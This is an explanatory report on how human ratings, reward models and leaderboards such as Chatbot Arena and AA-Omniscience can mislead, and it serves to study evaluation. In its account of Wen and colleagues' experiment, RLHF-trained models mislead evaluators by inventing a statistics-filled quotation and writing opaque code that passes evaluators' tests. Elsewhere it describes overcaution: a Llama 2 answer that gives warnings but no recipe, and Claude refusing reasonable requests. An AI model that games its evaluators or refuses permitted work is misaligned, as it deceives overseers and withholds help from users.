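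A separate group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer sounded. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn to favor a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

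Hosking and colleagues found a hint that this had already happened. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other chatbots at the same level of rated quality. They call the evidence preliminary because the chatbots differed in many ways besides their training method.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A year later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people's judgment of the same model before and after RLHF. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare how often the model was right with how often people thought it was.

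In the first task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. The real standard was stricter, since the program had to pass all the tests set for its problem, 34 on average.

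The researchers trained the reading model, based on Llama 2 7B, in two ways. One used a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests.

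Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether a model had been through RLHF:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
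| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval means that an evaluator was more than 50% confident that the answer was correct. It rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it missed.

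The trained reading model had become better at defending wrong answers. On a question about open-access journals, it invented a long quotation full of economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator to accept the answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

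Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Evaluators did not put in less effort after the models were trained, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. At least 71% of evaluators made more errors in each case, so a few gullible people did not account for the effect. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, correctness improved and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after the ordinary training.

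### Objections to the experiment

Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so they had to skim or rely on the model's argument. People with more time might have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues took the time limits from earlier studies. They acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' skill, and suggest studying how less or more capable evaluators would do.

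Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had hoped to build on the experiment, raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reading model had received only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not received the stories at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still earn more reward by arguing more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

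They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story information again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Unlike in the original setup, though, it did not fall as the reward rose, so the first result may also have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

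According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper presents the setup as standard RLHF and doesn't mention that the stories were shortened. Developers normally give a model the full text when they want it to answer questions about it.

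The critique is also limited, since it reran only one of the three setups and involved no human evaluators. On programming, it found that the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that confused evaluators, but most of the descriptions were complete. The original experiment remains good evidence that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points without more correct answers, and that people may not notice, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial training, where models usually have the information they need.

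### The same knowledge with fewer false answers

Caution can create the opposite confusion. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first guesses at the other 400 and gets them all wrong. The second declines 300 of them and gets 100 wrong. The table adds a third model with the same knowledge as the first, which declines 300 questions chosen at random:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are right |
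|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| Declines 300 it doesn't know | 600 | 100 | 300 | 86% |
| Declines 300 at random | 420 | 280 | 300 | 60% |

The second model gives 75% fewer false answers than the first. Each answers 600 questions correctly, so the second contains no more knowledge of the subjects.

The second model is nevertheless much better to use. Someone who acts on a wrong dose or date may be worse off than with no answer, while a user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. When the second model does answer, it is right 86% of the time, so its answers deserve more trust. Unlike the third model, it can also tell which questions it would get wrong. This is a real skill, usually called calibration, and a developer who improves it has good reason to report the improvement.

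Better calibration doesn't mean that a model knows more, though. A user who needs the answer to one of the 400 hard questions won't get it from either model. A fall in false answers isn't enough to establish even better calibration. The third model makes 30% fewer false statements than the first, but only because it answers fewer questions, and it also gives 180 fewer correct answers. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the number of correct answers as well as the number of false ones.

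Developers can adjust how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models with rewards for both correct answers and saying "I don't know". Changing the size of the "I don't know" reward shifted the balance between accuracy and avoiding false answers. Moderate rewards reduced false answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A large fall in false statements between two versions of a chatbot could therefore come from changing one training setting.

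### Claude 2.1 and TruthfulQA

On November 21, 2023, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* announced a "2x decrease in false statements" compared with Claude 2.0. Anthropic had asked both models difficult factual questions and counted incorrect claims, such as that Montero is Bolivia's fifth most populous city, separately from admissions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure." Anthropic wrote that Claude 2.1 was "significantly more likely to demur" than to give incorrect information.

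This resembles the step from the first model to the second. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* says that Claude 2.1 did not use a new base model, the underlying model that supplies most of a chatbot's knowledge. Many of the test's 150 questions were so hard that Anthropic did not expect a model to answer them correctly. Declining is usually the best response to such questions, so more caution could greatly reduce false statements while losing few correct answers. On easier questions, the same caution might lose more correct answers.

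Anthropic reasonably described the result as a gain in honesty and did not say that Claude 2.1 could recall more facts. But later in the announcement, it called this result and some others "accuracy improvements", which a reader could easily take to mean more correct answers.

Another result was a 30% reduction in incorrect answers about long documents. DailyAI reported that Claude 2.1 was "30% more likely to give a correct answer than before", which doesn't follow. If a model had been right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, a 30% reduction in errors would leave it wrong 14% of the time. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, it would be right 86% of the time, an increase of only 7.5%. The two percentages would match if, for example, the model had started with half its answers wrong and then replaced every avoided error with a correct answer.

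SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the new model was much more likely to decline to answer, but also told businesses to expect "greater certainty that they will receive more factual information". Based on the test, businesses could expect less false information, but had no reason to expect more facts.

A benchmark score can have the same ambiguity. TruthfulQA, published in 2021, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its main measure counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so a program that answered "I have no comment" to every question would score 100%. By that rule, the first model in the example would score 60% and the second 90%.

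TruthfulQA accounts for this by also scoring whether answers are informative. On the combined measure, which counts only answers that are both truthful and informative, the two models would tie at 60%. OpenAI used this measure when it introduced InstructGPT, reporting that the model scored about twice as high as GPT-3. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't decline to answer. A "TruthfulQA score" quoted without explanation could be for truthfulness alone, the combined measure, or the multiple-choice version.

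### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests, by contrast, give no credit for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blame this for much of the hallucination in language models. They argue that models produce some false statements after pre-training because they can't always distinguish true statements from false ones. They also argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because developers optimize models to do well on tests, and on most tests guessing scores better than leaving a blank.

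The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, so even a 1% chance makes it worth guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, the average is:

p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%. A model that adapts to a new penalty will give a different number of false answers even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

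Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards to change their scoring so that models no longer rank lower for admitting uncertainty. They don't think adding more tests for hallucination (confident false statements) will solve the problem.

### Separate scores for knowledge and guessing

In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test that reports the two separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

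Another language model sorts each answer into one of four categories. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in a unit where the right figure is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the numbers in these four categories, the test reports:

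Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions that the model did not get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are false. In the earlier example, 60% of the first model's answers were right, yet its hallucination rate is 100% because it guessed wrongly at every question it didn't know. The second model has a rate of 25%. Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a model can also lower its rate by being less precise.

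The first results showed why accuracy and the index had to be read together. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but guessed less and came first on the index with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and taken fourth place, as Jackson and colleagues point out, even though its accuracy would have been 0%.

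Scores have risen a great deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67 at its maximum effort setting. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate must be near 57%, allowing for rounding. The top-scoring model therefore still guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but its false answers are a small share of the total because it answers most questions correctly.

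Different models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are lowest at 4%, each at particular effort settings. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8%. A journalist could truthfully report that it hallucinates less than nearly every other model on the list, but the hallucination rate doesn't measure how many questions it can answer.

A model's hallucination rate can fall while its knowledge increases, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 51% instead of 92%. The firm also reported that accuracy had risen by four points, so the model was not just declining to answer more often. Most of the fall in false answers still came from guessing less. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 54%, for example,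 false answers would have fallen from 46 to about 23 per 100 questions. At the old rate of guessing, the extra knowledge alone would have reduced them only to about 42.

The update to version 1.1 also lowered most models' index scores, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The firm warns on its results page that the drop reflects the new question set, not a decline in the models. It now uses 3,000 questions.

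Accuracy makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' widely quoted Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the index now penalizes guessing. But it also lets a model raise its "intelligence" score by declining to answer more often. At these weights, a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about two points by itself. Whether that counts as a gain in intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes knowing when not to answer, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell which measure improved.

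### Caveats that don't depend on the facts

A model can also answer a question and then weaken the answer. On November 20, Horn (2026) complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add caveats or small disagreements that the facts don't justify. Horn quotes a Claude Opus 5.5 reply to a user, "the literal claim is wrong, but a weaker version of it is plausible", and says such phrases appear constantly and have little to do with whether the claim is true. Horn considers the habit less harmful than GPT-4o's flattery of users in 2025, but still bad for clear thinking.

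Caveats are useful when a model attaches them more often to false claims than to true ones. If a model qualifies 80 of 100 false claims but only 10 of 100 true ones, its caveats are a good warning sign. If it qualifies 80 of each, they don't help the reader tell which claims are true, however thoughtful they sound. Anyone with a list of claims already known to be true or false could run this test, but Horn's post contains no measurements. It is one user's impression, and users tend to remember the caveats that annoyed them.

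AA-Omniscience wouldn't detect the habit either. Its grader records a question as not attempted only if the model gives no answer, so a correct answer surrounded by needless doubts can still count as correct.

The evidence for a cause is even weaker. Horn offers three guesses: the models may be trying to avoid sycophancy, they may be imitating how knowledgeable people talk, or reinforcement learning may have rewarded caveats. The last would make the habit a reward-model artifact. But the ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected in 2023 count against that explanation, since people gave the cautious answers the lowest scores. If caveats do earn reward now, the reward may come from language models acting as judges, from separate scores for safety or honesty, or from people with different preferences.

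Training for safety can produce misplaced caution. Hosking and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone. Its answer contained warnings that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contained harmful ingredients, but no recipe. That was a 2023 model with a prompt that stressed safety, so the result is weak evidence about Opus 5.5. Finding the cause in current models would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after each stage of training, and only the companies that made these models have those versions.

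## 2024 to 2025: Chatbot Arena, style control and Llama 4 Maverick

AlpacaEval relied on one automatic judge and a fixed list of instructions. In Chatbot Arena, the ranking that companies and journalists quoted most by 2024, people ask their own questions and vote on whole answers, so length, layout and tone can affect the result. The site grew out of the research group LMSYS, became a company called LMArena in 2025 and has since shortened its name to Arena.

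### How votes become a score

Arena's scores come from a regression on the votes, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out. Each vote is one row of data. The model on the left of the screen gets a 1, the model on the right gets a −1, and every other model gets a 0. The regression then finds the strengths, written β, that best fit the recorded votes under the Bradley–Terry formula. On Arena's Elo-like scale, a lead of D points means:

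P(higher-rated model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The method can compare two models even if voters have never compared them directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each lead is worth 0.405 in log-odds. The leads add up to 0.81, so the method predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models, but it assumes that a single number can describe each model's chances against all the others.

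News reports often emphasized small leads. In August 2024, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* reported that a new version of ChatGPT-4o had scored 1314, 17 points ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. By the formula, the new leader would win about 52% of decisive votes between the two. Google had mentioned its own lead in a product keynote the day before. LMSYS announced that the new ChatGPT-4o showed "notable improvement in technical domains", citing a gain of more than 30 points in coding over the May version. A 30-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, which makes such near-ties easier to see.

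### A small model near the top

In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted it as "intelligence too cheap to meter". The model soon ranked in Arena's top three, and according to the trade site EEWorld, it was at one point tied for first with the full GPT-4o. Many users found these rankings hard to believe.

Chatbot Arena's visitors mostly asked questions that many models could answer, so other differences decided the votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argues that readers had treated the leaderboard as a ranking of which models could do the hardest tasks. GPT-4o-mini placed near the top three, which nobody would have expected on such a ranking.

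LMSYS published 1,000 of GPT-4o-mini's Arena comparisons and analyzed refusals, length and formatting. Interconnects reviewed some of them, especially those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusing a reasonable request is a fault, so GPT-4o-mini deserved some of its wins, but they didn't show that it could solve harder problems than Claude.

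### Adding style to the regression

In late August 2024, LMSYS introduced style control. It adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. These last three are written in Markdown, a simple code that chat windows turn into formatting. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(left wins) = logistic( (β_left − β_right) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

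Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. The regression estimates the model strengths (β) and the style effects (γ) together. Arena then ranks the models by β alone, which amounts to comparing them as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS calculates each difference as a share of the total:

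z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Its example is a gap of 20 tokens. Between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, few readers would notice the gap, and the formula gives 20/1020, or about 0.02. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, one is twice as long as the other, and the formula gives 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as large. AlpacaEval's formula, which uses the plain difference, would treat the two cases alike. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared:

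| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. When two models are equally strong, an answer that is one unit longer on the common scale has about a 56% chance of winning, compared with about 51% for an answer that is one unit higher in lists. The effect of lists looks more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

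The correction changed several models' positions. The table shows overall ranks, and its last column shows ranks on a subset of difficult prompts. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, latest version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2, 1 |
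| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4, 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5, 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14, 7 |

The small models GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell behind most of the leading models, and the Claude models rose. LMSYS also wrote that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth, and it gained only one place on hard prompts. ChatGPT-4o remained first under every version of the correction, so its lead didn't depend on these four features.

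For Claude 3 Opus, controlling for formatting alone made more difference than controlling for length alone, although length affects votes more overall. The size of a correction depends on the model's style as well as on voters' preferences. A model that rarely uses lists or bold type can gain more when the regression controls for them.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis could not prove that style caused the votes. As with AlpacaEval's correction, length and correctness may have a common cause. LMSYS gave the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Because each γ is the same for every model, the discount applies equally to worked reasoning and padding. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the two.

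### Removing the formatting and asking again

An experiment can avoid part of this problem by changing one feature of an answer at a time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used Arena prompts to collect answers that contained a particular feature, such as bold type, and made a copy of each answer without it. They produced 200 pairs for each feature and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and several open preference models to compare. An unbiased judge should choose each version about half the time.

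GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87.25%, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with lists 75.75%. The open models varied much more. The reward model ArmoRM chose bold type 98% of the time but showed almost no preference on lists, while another reward model, FsfairX, chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Chatbots tuned against different models could therefore learn quite different formatting.

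Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to judge these pairs, but they examined about 50,000 human votes from Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for losing answers. People also favored bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. They did not share its preference for emojis and links.

The researchers also found that a reward model could learn such a bias from very little data. They started with about 71,600 preference pairs, removed the examples containing bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version of an answer 57.5% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the bold version always won, or 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 88%. Adding the same share of pairs favoring lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

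They then used several reward models to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. Llama-3-8B already used bold type and lists heavily, and it used them more after every run, including the one whose reward model had no added bias. Changing the format is easier than improving the content, so training tends to increase the reward through format first.

Newer automatic judges also have biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people preferred those responses.

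### Cheerful answers

In April 2025, Arena extended style control to tone. It added emoji count to the regression and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, while "neutral" meant calm and factual.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to about 100 Arena points, far more than ChatGPT-4o's lead when it took first place the previous August. But these are raw win rates, so if stronger models also wrote more positive answers, their strength would account for part of the 64%.

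Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where a harsh reply does what the user asked.

After the new correction, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Arena again warned that cheerfulness and quality might be connected in ways the regression could not detect.

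### Is style part of quality?

When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. Arena took a similar view in July 2026, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because a chatbot has to communicate well. Someone fixing a router while reading instructions on a phone is better off with numbered steps. Extra words are also useful if a reader understands only the longer of two correct explanations.

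Critics reply that most voters don't read closely enough to reward clarity. Surge AI wrote that voters skim for two seconds and that the easiest way to climb the ranking is to write at length and add bold headers and bullet points. Surge sells human-labelled data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest, and its two-second figure is rhetorical. But its claim that long, heavily formatted answers win votes fits both LMSYS's regression and Zhang and colleagues' count.

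LMArena called human preference "a core metric to AI progress" when it announced $100 million in funding in May 2025. Readers could easily take a high score on such a metric to mean that a model is more intelligent.

Both sides can be right about style because people use Arena scores, as they used AlpacaEval's, both to choose a chatbot and to judge its intelligence. Layout and tone may well matter to someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions, but a claim of greater intelligence needs a test with known answers, which style control doesn't provide.

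Arena's later work on factual accuracy shows how far preference and correctness can diverge. For a ranking launched in July 2026, Arena extracted over 2 million factual claims from models' answers and had AI search agents check them. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate on average. Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, from 2025.

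Other companies' models may still have been improving despite these results, because the check covers only claims that a web search can verify and is a poor measure of coding or reasoning. It also doesn't penalize an answer that makes no such claims. But voters' growing approval was evidently not a reliable sign of more accurate answers. The factual ranking weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%, and visitors have to switch it on.

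### Style control as the default

Scale AI, another data company, built style control into its own leaderboard from the start. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to show the user a second, anonymous answer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

Scale's regression adjusts for length, Markdown and the time an answer takes to load. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, ranked first before the adjustment and fourth after it. GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale adjusted for formatting alone, but ranked ninth again with all three adjustments.

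Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale suggests that they associated the wait with deeper thought. They might have been right about models that reason at length before answering. Adjusting for loading time alone lowered the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, this adjustment removed a real gain along with the bias, much as controlling for length can penalize worked solutions.

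A preference ranking can also miss a real gain. In Scale's data, the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but had no consistent advantage overall, because most users asked easier questions, where reasoning made little difference.

Arena now appears to apply style control by default as well. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there, which implies that other leaderboards already defaulted to the style-adjusted score. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for votes from a new kind of battle. One corrects for voters favoring the answer on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage to models from the company behind the earlier answers in the conversation.

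A 2026 text score therefore estimates how a model would do if response styles were equal, and voters may prefer the model more or less often than its rank suggests. Arena doesn't always make this clear. On a help page updated in March 2026, Arena says each leaderboard ranks models by how often people prefer them, and doesn't mention style control.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 as an open model that anyone could download. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta praised the model's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, that score was above GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Meta did disclose that the score belonged to an experimental version, but listed it among the released model's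 merits, so a reader could easily have missed the distinction.

Testers soon noticed that the model they downloaded behaved differently from the one on Arena. On April 8, Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) found that the model's answers in those battles were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons.

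Arena then tested the version that people could download. By April 12 it stood 32nd, with a score reportedly near 1273. If that figure is right, the two versions were 144 points apart:

P(experimental version wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

The experimental version would be expected to win about 70% of decisive votes against the released one. Against a rival rated halfway between them, the experimental version would win about 60% and the released version about 40%. A customer who chose Maverick over that rival because of its experimental version's 1417 rating would have received a model that usually lost to the rival.

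Style control would have given only a weak warning. After adjustment for four features of length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Either its special training had improved something besides those features, or it appealed to voters in ways they didn't capture. Its further drop in Arena's test of tone and emojis supports the second explanation, but doesn't rule out the first.

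Meta told reporters that it had been experimenting, and TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gives its fuller explanation, that it had tuned the Arena version for conversation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to outside services that were still setting up the models, which he expected to take several days. Setup problems may explain some early complaints, but they can't fully explain the uneven quality, because Meta acknowledged that it had trained the two versions differently. In Scale's September ranking, five months later, Maverick was still 12th of 13 models.

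The released model was better than its Arena rank might suggest. Maverick scored 49 on a set of seven standard tests run by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind GPT-4o (50) and DeepSeek V3 (53). It used about half as many active parameters per token as DeepSeek V3. It was weak on long documents, correctly answering 28.1% of questions about 120,000-token stories, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

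A low Arena rank can mislead as easily as a high one. The Decoder noted that older models such as Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that score differences were often marginal.

Some coverage credited the wrong model even after the two versions were known to differ. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported the switch clearly but still said the experimental version's near-top ranking showed the growing power of open models, even though people could not download that version.

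### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later in April 2025, researchers from Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reports that Meta had been testing many versions at once. Using battles collected from the site between January and March, they identified 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in the weeks before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and no academic laboratory had any. The paper acknowledges that Cohere's models also compete on Arena.

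A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score tends to overstate its model's strength. Each score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several scores has probably benefited from good luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

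Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard its lower scores benefits from this noise. The more important disagreement is about how much it benefits. In a simulation, the researchers found that private testing could add many points, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this would disappear as new votes came in.

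A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. The margins of error for the Aya-Vision-8B copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a company submitted 27 identical models with errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about 22 points too high, which corresponds to winning only 53% of votes against an equal model. Luck can therefore explain little of a 144-point gap.

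New votes don't correct for selection when the versions really differ. If some are chattier or use more emojis, and the company releases the version that voters like best, new voters will probably like it too, because they share the old voters' tastes. Arena argued that it is good to help companies find their best models this way, which is true if "best" means most preferred. But choosing among 27 models by their votes resembles the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied in 2022, with whole models in place of single answers. It selects for whatever earns votes, including any features that voters overrate.

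The researchers could count Meta's private models but couldn't see their scores, so the paper doesn't show that Meta chose its experimental version this way. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* went beyond this evidence when it described the leaderboard as "frequently manipulated by powerful companies".

Companies also receive data from Arena, and the paper tests what a developer could gain by training on it. The researchers trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That objection is fair, but the same training brought only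 limited benefits on other tasks, as one would expect if the models had mostly adapted to one kind of test.

Arena also rejected the claim that it had secretly favored large companies. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. In September 2025 it began marking scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived.

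The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, address the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had also called for Arena to publish every private score, but Arena has not adopted that proposal. Companies may still test several versions anonymously and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares those results only with the company.

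## 2025: Flattery released as better personality in GPT-4o and Grok 4.1

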